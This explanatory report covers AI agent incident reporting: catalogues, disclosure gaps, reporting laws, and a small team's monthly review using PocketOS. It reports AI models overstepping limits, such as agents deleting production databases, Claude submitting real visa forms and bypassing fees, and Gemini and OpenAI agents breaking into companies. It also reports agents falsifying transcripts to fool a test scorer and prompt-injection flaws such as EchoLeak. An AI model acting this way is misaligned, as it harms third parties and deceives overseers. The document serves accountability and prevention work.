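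There is no affected version either, because the same agent with the same model cancelled the right lessons the week before. This time it called the cancelling tool with a date but no teacher's name, and the tool treats a blank name as every teacher. The request, the model and the tool all contributed. The owners fix the problem well by making the name compulsory, but they have no one to send the fix to because nobody else has this tool.

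The swimming school's developer can prove the October flaw to anyone by sending a link. If the owners give their agent the November request again, it may fill in the name correctly 29 times out of 30. They may not be able to run the same test, because the supplier may have replaced the model by then. Other people can't run it without the owners' tool, settings and instructions, which are private, as are the logs.

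Nobody assigns the agent's mistake a severity score, and the AI Incident Database could give it an incident number only after a public report. There is also no obvious group to warn. The affected business and its customers already know, and nobody knows which other companies have agents with a similar tool and could learn from the mistake.

The owners also have good reasons to say nothing. Teachers might leave, a competitor might quote the postmortem, and the logs contain students' names. Ezell and colleagues add that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from sharing logs, and that uncertainty about liability discourages full reports. Unless a law requires the three owners to report the mistake, they alone can decide whether to disclose it. Suppliers of published software would often prefer silence too, but someone who finds a flaw can disclose it without their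 consent.

The public therefore hears mostly from people who had a reason to talk. Crane was in a dispute with his suppliers, and Grigorev teaches the tool that deleted his database. Amazon, which disputes the cause of its outages, has not published the logs.

The CVE Program is working out which AI problems belong on its list. Its AI working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number, according to CVE Board minutes. This could improve the record of flaws in agent products, but it would do little to document the cancelled lessons, because the list covers exploitable flaws and that incident involved no attacker.

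### What an investigator would need

Even if the owners announced what had happened, readers might not learn why. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information investigators need to find the causes of an agent incident.

| Information | What it includes | What it could show about the cancelled lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, text the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, times | Whether the agent had the teacher's name and dropped it |
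| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, records of recent changes, access to the same system for a rerun | Whether an update had changed how the agent uses tools |
| Tool information | The tool's version, instructions, permissions and errors, and its state before and after | That a blank name means everyone |

In this case, the tool information would be the easiest to publish because it contains no student's name. It would also be the most useful to outsiders because it would prompt other teams to check what their own tools do with a blank field.

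Ezell and colleagues recommend that a published report include the exact model version, a description of the tools and the parts of the log that aren't sensitive, while the company keeps the full logs for investigators who ask. This is sensible, but it works only if the logs still exist. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers to store nothing. A customer who first asks the supplier in January about a mistake an agent made in November may find that the logs are gone.

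A CVE number doesn't guarantee that this information is public. EchoLeak has one, and the public advisories describe what the attack did to Microsoft's assistant, but Ezell and colleagues found that they leave out details that would explain why it worked. The assistant may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. To judge whether Microsoft's fix is adequate, they would also need documentation of its defences before and after the fix. With the calendar package, anyone can examine the flaw and the fix by comparing two versions of the code.

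### What the catalogues hold

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are the two most cited catalogues of AI failures in general. Both rely on news articles, and neither systematically collects any of the three kinds of information in the table above. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry partly because of this gap.

| | Where records come from | What they classify | Agent's tools and safeguards |
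|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, grouped by incident | Harm and, optionally, autonomy and technical causes | Only if a report mentions them |
| OECD monitor | News articles, grouped by event | Harm, severity, people affected, location | No required field |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | Who or what acted, how the event became public, its mechanism, whether anyone suffered harm | Fields for both, mostly blank |

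General categories can hide differences that matter for prevention. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A catalogue could list both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even though engineers would need to fix a different problem in each.

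For the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched sources ranging from security advisories and academic papers to press and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that supported it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
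|---|---|---|
| Somebody reported a flaw to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Somebody observed an attack or attempt in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| An agent or other AI system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

Almost three fifths of the records come from people who went looking for weaknesses, much as they do with ordinary software. The cancelled lessons could be recorded only if the owners or a student told somebody, and then only as another failure without an attacker.

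In 390 of the 487 records, the source doesn't describe how safeguards performed, so a team can't use counts from these records to learn whether approval steps or read-only credentials stop agents from doing damage. The field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487. Gaps in the sources can't fully explain this, because the registry includes the deletion at Replit, and press accounts show that the agent there could change a live database. The "unknown" entries probably also reflect how hard it is to turn scattered descriptions of access into one consistent category.

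#### Why 24% is not a risk

Of the registry's 336 records of generative AI systems taking action, 81 (24%) describe harmful events. That percentage is not the chance that an agent, or an agent's failure, causes harm, because the registry has no records of runs that went well or failures that owners kept quiet about.

The percentage also depends heavily on who publishes. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that site's records, the percentage would be 31%, even though agents' behavior would be the same. Without the ten largest sources, it would be 40%.

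The figures for autonomy are even easier to misuse. There are good reasons to require approval before an agent deletes something, but this catalogue doesn't measure the benefit. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those where the agent needed approval for important actions and 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. But nearly all the records with approval steps are researchers' demonstrations or privately reported flaws, which rarely involve victims. Only two are attacks in actual use or failures without an attacker, and both caused harm. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the results ranged from 34% to 45%, with approval steps at 41% and full autonomy at 45%.

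Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have a conflict of interest in what they collected and how they classified it, because their employer sells security products for agents. One person made or settled the original classifications, and a second checked them while seeing the first person's answers, so nobody has measured whether two people working separately would agree. The team plans a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they closed the collection in September 2026. The conflict is a reason for caution about which events they included, but a weaker reason to doubt the fields they left blank, since a security company gains little by admitting that it can't tell which safeguards work.

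### What developers publish about their agents

Companies that sell agents could fill part of the gap by publishing how they test their agents and what has gone wrong. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this information on 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They checked eight safety topics for each agent, including protective measures, outside testing and known incidents, and 135 of the 240 fields were empty.

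Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document on safety and testing: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics.

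Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gave an earlier count of five. Both counts cover information up to the end of 2025, so the increase may have more to do with the search than with the agents. Customers can't tell whether the other 22 agents had no problems or had problems that nobody published.

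The index is limited as evidence of secrecy. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and correspondence with developers, so an empty field doesn't mean the company did no testing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents. The index also leaves out agents that can only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

More openness from developers would still leave most failures only partly explained. Many businesses build their agents on another company's platform, such as HubSpot's. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform company can't anticipate everything its customers will do with the agent, and the customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. If such an agent cancels the wrong lessons, each company has only part of the explanation.

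### Where the code record is thin too

Agent failures leave a thinner public record than code flaws mainly because most of what an agent does depends on one customer's private tools and permissions. The contrast between code and agents is therefore partly one between published products and private systems. Moltbook's missing access rules were a flaw in code, but they affected one website, and there was no new version for anyone else to install. By the rule of thumb about other users, the flaw would probably not qualify for a CVE number. It is public because Wiz found it and wrote about it. The music site's leaky booking page might have left no public record. EchoLeak was a flaw in an agent product with many customers, and it got a CVE number.

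AI-written code also has a gap of its own, because the public record of a flaw seldom shows whether a model wrote the faulty lines. Some tools sign their commits (saved changes to a program), and others leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for such traces. In the data up to December 2024, they found settings files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, but signs of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Cursor had settings files in 28,909 projects and left no trace in commits. (A settings file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not that it wrote any particular line.)

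The number of agent commits researchers find also depends on how they search. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits from Claude Code's own account in the October 2025 data. When they also searched commit messages for its signature, they found 850,157, about thirty times as many, and they don't know how many they still missed.

*LLMVul* (2026) describes a scan of 321,000 commits in 1,200 repositories, in which 2.2% of the commits carried any sign of an AI tool. That figure covers only labeled commits, and nobody knows how many of the others contain AI-written code.

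#### Tracing flaws to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab runs the *Vibe Security Radar*, the best-known attempt to connect the CVE list with AI authorship. It lists 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026. The lab rates 43 of them high or critical. One, in a program called Anchorr, let ordinary users of the chat service Discord steal all the program's secrets.

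The calendar package illustrates the method described on the project's own page, Vibe Security Radar. The software starts with the published advisory and finds the commit that fixed the flaw. It then searches the Git history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that commit carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, the software uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw. The package counts only if it passes every step, so it would not count if the owners had pasted in code from a chatbot and committed it under their own names.

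The lab scanned 46,831 advisories, but only about 11,000 (24%) had a fix it could examine. It can't examine closed-source code or flaws without a public patch. This excludes Lovable's flaw, probably the most famous CVE about AI-built apps, because there is no fixed version to trace. The count of 78 is therefore likely to be far too low, though it could also include some mistakes because a language model makes the final judgment.

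The count has grown quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an article from April 2026 based on a slightly earlier total of 74, reports about 18 cases for 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* breaks the 56 down into 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. This doesn't show that AI-written code was getting worse. People were using the tools more, and the number of CVEs from all causes was rising too. Nor does the list show which tool is the most dangerous. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures. (Copilot can be both conspicuous and nearly invisible because it has several forms. Its autonomous agent commits code under its own name, whereas its suggestions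 inside an editor usually go in under the developer's.)

The lab is trying to recognise AI-written code by its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors. If this works, the lab could find cases without signatures. It could also mistake human-written code for AI-written code, because people who work with AI tools may pick up the same habits.

#### More records, more press

Seventy-eight is a small number next to the CVE list, which gained 48,171 entries in 2025 and about 174 a day in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June and 2,500 in July. The July figure was about five times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills.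 People who process the reports told a CVE Program conference in July that their workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), and the list is less useful than its size suggests if nobody has time to check or score the entries.

Agent failures have a worse public record of causes than code flaws do, but probably a better record of consequences. A CVE entry can identify the faulty versions and the fix without showing whether anyone was harmed. With agents, the harm is often the only thing the public knows for certain. Almost everyone who has read about PocketOS knows that rental companies lost their bookings, but nobody outside the companies involved knows what the agent had read before it deleted the disk.

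Agent failures also get more press than most code flaws, since a deleted company database makes a better story than a missing access rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing. The attention can help, as when Railway's chief executive stepped in at PocketOS after Crane's post had spread, and when OpenAI released details about the Hugging Face attack under public pressure. But more articles about an incident don't necessarily add new sources, and nearly everything written about PocketOS goes back to Crane's post and Railway's reply.

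## Who must report an incident, and to whom

People harmed by an AI agent's mistake often learn about it only when the agent's developer tells them. On July 18, 2026, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved homicide through their website. Anthropic told them on October 7 that one of its models had sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to think up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

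The next day Anthropic notified the State Department of 20 visa applications that a model had submitted during testing. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model submitted one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and used that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

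Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. Besides submitting forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement for some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its webpage-fetching tool. Anthropic describes the effects as minimal and says it has notified every government agency involved.

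### Slow to notice, slow to tell

Google and OpenAI had similar news to deliver in September.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the affected party learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | Unclear, though Google says it contacted them | September 18 |
| OpenAI's models get into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | September | Late September |
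| Claude sends a false police tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 |

OpenAI waited about a month to tell Australia, and then wrote to a general email address (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this took too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026), and OpenAI apologised (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). It had held back its preliminary findings until it finished its own investigation, which it now regrets (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). A company understandably wants to get its facts right before it alarms a government, but the owner of a website can start checking its own logs as soon as it hears anything.

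Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, told Google's Gemini to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and the test had internet access by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one of three cases and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed this nearly two months after Irregular had told the developers, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". That is fair with regard to the public, but the three companies may have known much earlier.

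In all three cases, the developer took longer to notice the event than to tell anyone about it. Anthropic took even longer to notice an intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which happened in January but wasn't found until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

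Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally start when a company discovers it. A 72-hour deadline would have helped Australia but done little for the Philadelphia police, because most of their twelve-week delay came before Anthropic noticed anything.

### The duties in law

The laws aimed at AI incidents apply mainly to the developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Whom it binds | What counts | Deadline | What becomes public |
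|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | The same | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the worst disruptions, to national authorities | Nothing automatically |
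| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Probably little, if the state follows California |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Probably little, if the state follows California |

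Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now take effect in December 2027 for most systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, Article 73 applies to almost nothing.

#### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell short

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Their conclusion follows from the wording of the law, even though the attack compromised 41 production machines.

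SB 53 covers a stolen or uncontrolled model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The attack injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The law has one further category that doesn't require harm, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This category provides the best argument that OpenAI owed a report, because some of its agents falsified parts of their transcripts. However, the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool a test's scorer. California's reading is probably right, and the threshold itself needs to change. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly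 met the threshold.

#### What the AI Office is investigating

OpenAI notified the EU. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack, because the only harm in the Act's definition that it may have caused is serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

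As well as judging OpenAI's conduct, the investigation could therefore settle whether the Act covers a break-in without casualties. If the AI Office decides that it does, developers will have to report such attacks in Europe even when California doesn't require it. If the Office decides otherwise, OpenAI will have got into trouble over a report it didn't have to make, which may discourage other companies from reporting voluntarily.

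### Washington in October

No single federal law governs the disclosure of dangerous AI behaviour in the United States. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a bill that would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight, but the bill had not become law as of September.

The visa applications prompted the White House to act without one. On October 9 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that companies disclose incidents and repair the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but Aydogan notes that its statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. It did warn that "a failure to take responsibility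 will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that didn't report an incident would risk angering the White House, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required a report.

The obligation to report incidents to federal officials came before there was a process for doing so. At its first formal meeting, a few days after the demand, the task force told Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design one.

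The day after that meeting, the federal standards agency (NIST), the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. In Hoefer's summary of their definitions, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the rules or security measures meant to limit it, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

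These definitions would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and probably the visa applications. They exclude events caused mainly by an adversary, such as a prompt injection, so the theft at Cline would have counted as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This division is sensible because a company needs to know whether an attacker manipulated its agent or the agent went too far on its own.

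Developers can report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The practices also include preserving evidence, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, finding the root cause, and strengthening controls before restarting the system. OpenAI might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if it had strengthened its controls before restarting its tests in July.

The practices don't cover PocketOS, although its agent also took a drastic step that nobody had requested. PocketOS was using a finished product, and the document is about training and testing.

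### Proposals to widen the net

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Reporting rules should cover near misses.
2. They should also cover what models do during training, testing and a company's internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious cases.
4. It should be easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. The rules should specify which data developers have to keep.
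6. Regulators should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Developers should have to plan repairs, regulators should check that they make them, and the whole industry should hear the lessons.

The second is the most urgent, because the intrusions by OpenAI's and Google's models all happened during training or testing. The fourth gets less attention than it deserves. Hugging Face did not know for more than a week whose agents had broken in. If it had been able to identify them, it could have called OpenAI during the attack.

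None of the seven directly requires a developer to look for incidents. The fifth helps indirectly, since Anthropic was able to find the January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcripts. A regulator could also ask companies how they search their logs and how long they took to discover their last few incidents.

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, objects that these reporting rules focus on too few companies. New York's law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the lab's response to the law, argues that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the place where people use it are better guides to risk. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS support this argument, because those agents were dangerous due to their access to production, which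 no measure of training compute would reveal.

Another gap is that developers of models with downloadable weights can't report what happens on other people's machines, because they can't see it. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which such models powered a worm, a program that spread from one device to the next and changed its strategy as it went. They want every company in the chain behind an agent to report incidents. For the PocketOS incident, that would have meant reports from Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself, each of which had part of the record.

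They also point out that no standards exist yet for AI incident reports or the analysis afterwards. Without standards, four companies could submit accounts that nobody can combine, much as Crane's and Railway's accounts seemed to conflict until someone checked which backups each could see.

### The case for narrow thresholds

The main practical objection to wider reporting is that it would produce too many reports to handle. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the second found only the four intrusions Anthropic already knew about. A rule that required a report for every suspicious transcript would overwhelm any regulator. The people who process ordinary software flaws already struggle with the volume, even though they have had decades to get organised.

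*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, emphasises getting "actionable information" to the right people in time. Some of the forum's members already share information under an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous new capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, and the institute found the details of its use unclear. It may well help the members, but it does nothing for an Australian government department.

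Legal exposure is a harder problem. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report, and they will remove the most useful details.

This legal exposure has limits, though. The main US law against hacking requires intent, and Fischer and Presta think it is hard to identify anyone responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Merken and Scarcella note that staying silent is also risky, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses.

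Reports can also help attackers, for instance by describing an unfixed flaw. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October disclosure partly for this reason and partly because the organisations had asked it to. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay publication, but a weak reason to keep the report from a regulator or the victim. Palmer and Khan both reported flaws privately before publishing them, and the same order would work for incident reports. A regulator would have to guard its files well, since a collection of unfixed flaws is an obvious target.

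The risk of too many reports is likewise a reason to ask for less detail about minor events rather than ignore everything short of a catastrophe. A near miss could take five lines on a form, and only a break-in would need a full investigation. The *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports a similar mixed system, in which the law requires some reports and companies and citizens can volunteer others. According to the explainer, the existing databases depend on volunteers and irregular donations.

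### Does protection bring candour?

GovAI's sixth recommendation, legal protection for early and honest reports, has a long precedent in aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can confidentially report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. Somebody who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or a suspended licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

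The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, started its own reporting scheme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA because people are reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that can take away their licence. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them from punishment. Its air traffic service had been getting about 15 reports a year and received more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The increase presumably came from more reporting rather than more danger. But Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so the increase doesn't show how much protection alone would have achieved.

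There is good evidence that protection brings more reports, at least for individuals, but it will transfer less easily to AI developers. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name hides the person. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and readers would have recognized the company in a report about "a developer" whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company's lawyers also have to clear its report, whereas a pilot can file one without anyone's approval.

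Protection might therefore work better for a developer's employees. A confidential channel to some body other than the regulator would have given OpenAI's on-call staff another place to report the agents' message board in June. (It might not have helped, since they had advised that the test could continue and evidently didn't think it was dangerous.)

Aviation also keeps near misses separate from accidents, which official investigators examine whether or not the airline agrees. An AI scheme should do the same. There is good reason to protect a company that reports an agent's failed escape attempt, but much less reason to protect it from the consequences of a break-in because it reported promptly. In either case, the company should still have to tell any victim.

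### What a small firm owes

If the music site's agent deleted the bookings again, the three owners would not have to file an AI incident report with anyone, because they haven't trained a frontier model, a booking calendar isn't a high-risk system, and the federal practices don't apply to them. The same is true of almost any small firm whose agent destroys the firm's own data.

They may owe other reports, and these depend on whose data it was and what they have signed.

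All 50 US states require companies to notify people after a breach that exposes certain types of personal information, as Merken and Scarcella explain. Deleting data doesn't expose it, so a deletion usually doesn't require notice. The leaky booking page is a closer case, but many of these laws apply to details such as bank account or social security numbers, so a stranger reading only names, phone numbers and lesson times might not have triggered them. Healthcare and finance have stricter federal rules.

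European data protection law is broader, and it can apply to an American team with European customers. It counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, so a deletion can qualify even if nobody has seen the data. The owners would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, and tell the people affected if the risk was high. Losing a morning's records of piano lessons probably wouldn't require notice, but a clinic that lost its patients' medication records probably would have to give it. The law requires a written record of the breach in either case.

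If a music school pays the site to manage its pupils' bookings, European law requires the site to tell the school about an incident without undue delay. PocketOS was in a similar position, since the lost bookings belonged to its customers' businesses. Contracts can demand more than the law does, and many set their own deadline for reporting security incidents, sometimes as short as a day. Cyber insurance usually requires prompt notice too, and the insurer may refuse to pay an owner who spends a week investigating first.

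A company listed on a US stock exchange must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS might have been material, but PocketOS isn't listed, and the same loss at a large company would hardly matter to shareholders.

None of these rules specifically requires a notice to say whether an AI agent was involved, so the owners of the music site could send every required notice on time and in good faith and describe the cause as an accidental deletion.

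## How a small team can use incident reports

The owners of the music site rarely have to report their agent's mistakes, but they can learn from other companies' mistakes in about an hour a month, without a security specialist.

Some of Railway's customers did a short version of this after the PocketOS deletion. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, one customer describes adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post. Someone also replies that customers should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key in a random file. That may be right, but Crane's team didn't know its token was dangerous. Few people could list every key on their machines from memory, so a team has to check its own system before it can tell whether a report applies.

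### An hour a month

1. Choose a report about an agent with access similar to the team's own (5 minutes).
2. Find the account of somebody who was there, and the other side's account if there is one (10 minutes).
3. Write down what happened, one event per line (10 minutes).
4. Next to each event, name the barrier that would have stopped it or limited the damage (10 minutes).
5. Write down whether the team's own system has that barrier (5 minutes).
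6. Test the answers (15 minutes).
7. Record the results, and who will repair what by when (5 minutes).

Repairs take extra time.

Reports about agents with access similar to that of a team's own agent are more useful to it than reports about the same product. For example, a team whose agent can run commands on a live database should read about other agents that could do so, whoever made them. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the public site of the catalogue that Kumar and colleagues describe, lets readers filter records by kind of event, autonomy and supplier.

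A team should use a catalogue entry only to find the original report. The AI Incident Database's material on PocketOS refers to Crane's post, for example, so the team should read that post. Sometimes there is no original to find. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine computer outages that made the news in one week of November, but Hochstein found nothing about how the failures at United Airlines and Marriott had happened. The team should then pick another report, because it can't identify the missing barriers without knowing the sequence of events.

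### PocketOS as a worked example

Suppose it is December, and the music site has one coding agent, one cloud account and one database. Since the deletion in June, the agent has worked only in staging and the database has had hourly backups. The owners choose PocketOS because their agent also works in staging while production runs in the same cloud account. They read Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and then Railway's reply, and fill in this table:

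| What happened at PocketOS | Missing barrier | The owners' answer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it alone | No permission can prevent this | A written rule says to stop and ask | None | Not counted as a barrier |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | No production keys where the agent can read them | "We cleared those out in June" | Search the agent's machine | Passed: two keys, both for staging |
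| A token made for web domains could delete disks | Tokens that allow only what the task needs | Yes | Use the staging keys to request a list of production databases | Passed: the host refused |
| The host deleted the disk at once | Deletion protection or a delay | Yes | Try to delete a throwaway database with the same settings | Passed: the host refused |
| The recent backups became unavailable with the disk | Backups that outlast the database | Yes, hourly ones | Turn off the throwaway database's protection, delete it and look for its backup | **Failed: the backup was gone.** Repair: a nightly copy in a second cloud account |
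| For more than a day, nobody knew whether the data would come back | A practised restore | Only the one in June | Restore drill | Planned for January |

To search for keys, an owner logs in as the agent and runs a command that lists every readable file containing certain words:

```
grep -rIlE "token|secret|password|api_key" /home/agent
```

The command prints file names but not the keys. It will miss a key with an unusual label, and the agent may be able to read folders the command doesn't search, so a clean result is a good sign but not proof that the agent can't read any keys.

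The failed check is the most useful line in the table because the owners had answered "yes" before testing it. They had hourly backups but had never needed to restore one after deleting the database itself. For the test, they created a database with ten made-up bookings, backed it up and deleted it. Their host deleted the backup too.

The repair took one owner three hours the following week. A nightly job now copies the backup to storage in a second cloud account with its own login. The agent can't read the job's credential, which can add files to that storage but can't change or delete them. The owner then deleted another throwaway database and found its copy still in the second account. The owners marked the line as repaired only after this test.

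That month, their agent could not have repeated the PocketOS deletion, because it had no key that worked on production. The repair was still worth three hours, since an owner making a mistake or someone with a stolen laptop could have deleted the database and its backups in the same way.

### A restore drill

A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or unreadable. In January, instead of reviewing a report, the owners spend their hour practicing a restore using only the copy in the second account.

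| Start | What the owners do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Find the login for the second account, which is on one owner's phone | 11 |
| 14:11 | Download the copy, which is 1.4 GB | 3 |
| 14:14 | Load it into a new, empty database | 9 |
| 14:23 | Count the bookings: 9,618, against 9,640 in production | 6 |
| 14:29 | Connect a test copy of the website and open a teacher's calendar | 12 |
| 14:41 | Finish | 41 in total |

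After the drill, the owners can record that restoring the site takes about 41 minutes and loses everything since 2 AM, which was 22 bookings that day. If a day's bookings are too much to lose, they could make a backup every hour. The easiest improvement is to keep the login where all three can find it, since finding it took 11 of the 41 minutes.

For comparison, teachers had no calendar for five hours after the June deletion, and Grigorev waited almost a day for AWS to recover his data.

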